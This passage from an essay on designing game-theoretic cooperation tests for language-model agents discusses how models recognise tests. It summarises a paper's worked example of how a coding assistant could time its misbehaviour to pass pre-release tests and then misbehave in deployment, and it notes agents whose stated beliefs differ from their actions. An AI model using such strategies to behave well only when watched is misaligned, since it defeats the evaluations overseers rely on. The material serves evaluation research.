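These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on that recognition. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which changing the internal activity linked to recognition also changed safety-related behaviour. Recognising a test could raise or lower a cooperation score. A model might cooperate to make a good impression, or defect because it thinks that is the textbook answer or because no real person will lose anything.

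*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the most worrying case, in which a model changes its behaviour to pass a test. In the paper's example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never misbehaves, and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant benefits from misbehaving after release and gains nothing from behaving well.

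- If it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time regardless, it has almost no chance of passing.
- If it can always tell a test from real use, it passes every test and then misbehaves every time.
- If it can never tell, its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 uses. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing and misbehaves about 10 times after release.
- If real use often contains an unmistakable sign, such as a payment that really goes through, it may do best to behave well until it sees one. More tests then don't help.

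The last case is a serious problem for simple games because an open setting contains many things that no sandbox does. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simplified and that some researchers expect realistic tests to remain feasible. An agent doesn't need a hidden plan to behave differently when tested. Their paper describes digital organisms that evolved to reproduce slowly only when researchers checked their speed.

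### When the stated rules are wrong

A complete description of the rules gives an agent correct beliefs only if it is true. Some experimenters misdescribe a game on purpose. Long and Teplica, for example, gave models a false name for their co-player. Others do so by accident. In 2026, some evaluations that designers had described as closed turned out to have live internet access, so agents could affect real organisations through actions they had reason to consider part of an exercise. The OpenAI agents that found and contacted each other were in a similar position, since each should have been alone.

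When a test's stated rules differ from its actual rules, the cooperation score measures behaviour under the stated rules, while the consequences depend on the actual ones. If agents learn to distrust descriptions, scores from accurately described tests also become hard to interpret, because the experimenter no longer knows what an agent believes about the game.

### Removing one item at a time

A better experiment would start with one repeated game and a prompt that states all seven items on the first section's list. Seven other prompts would each leave out one item. Every version would need a matching control that changes the wording by about as much without removing any information. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) shows why these controls are needed. It changed the wording of its prompts at the same point that opponents became more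 sophisticated, and acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects.

Each game would have new payoffs, and their ranking would vary, so the same style of prompt could describe a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a harmony game. Partners would include copies of the model, other models, and scripts that reciprocate or always defect.

Mixed groups matter because a model that succeeds with copies of itself may fail when one partner is a different model. In the climate game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The failures usually happened because Qwen skipped its last payment.

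The experimenter would also ask what the agent expects its partner to do. Asking during the game could change the next move, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, put the question and the decision in separate conversations with the same information. They then make two checks, which a game with a hidden partner type could use as follows:

1. Among cases in which the agent states the same probability that its partner is a reciprocator, its moves shouldn't help to predict which partners really are. If they do, the agent's choices use information that its answer leaves out.
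2. As the stated probability rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are more valuable against a reciprocator.

An agent that answers and acts at random would pass the first check, so the second is necessary too. Yamin and colleagues found that in medical diagnosis tasks, models' stated beliefs left out some of the information in their decisions, but only a little for the strongest models. Answers may be less reliable in games. Sobotka and colleagues found that in four of five tasks, models' answers were less accurate than the information in their internal activity.

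The altruist and the strategist would now behave differently. The strategist's cooperation would rise and fall with its stated belief and disappear when its partner couldn't see its moves. The altruist's cooperation would depend on neither, but it would change if the experimenter changed how much cooperation helped the partner. An agent acting from habit wouldn't respond to any of these changes.

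With eight prompts, three games, five kinds of partner and 30 repetitions, the experiment would need 3,600 games for each model, not counting the wording controls. That is large but feasible, since Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games in total. If cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across repetitions, the difference between two prompts with the same game and partner would have a standard error of about 8 points. Without combining results across partners, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

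Existing studies include most of these parts, but none combines them all. Erdogan and colleagues varied one thing the agents knew, but in their main comparisons each model played with copies of itself. Huynh and colleagues used mixed groups and scripted partners, but always gave the full rules and history and didn't ask what the agents expected others to do. Sobotka and colleagues measured beliefs about hidden types, but the opponents in their repeated games never reacted to the model's moves. De Melo and colleagues left some partners' reputations unknown and compared what models expected with what they chose, but all the partners followed scripts.

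These studies also don't show whether leaving an item out of the prompt changes how sure a model is that it is in a test. In the invented example above, suppose a prompt without the other side's payoffs appears in 20 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real conversations. The model should then be only 80 per cent sure that it is in a test. If it cooperates more or less as a result, the experimenter could mistake this for the effect of not knowing the payoffs. To detect this, the experimenter would have to ask the model how sure it is that it is in a test, in a separate conversation for every version of the prompt.
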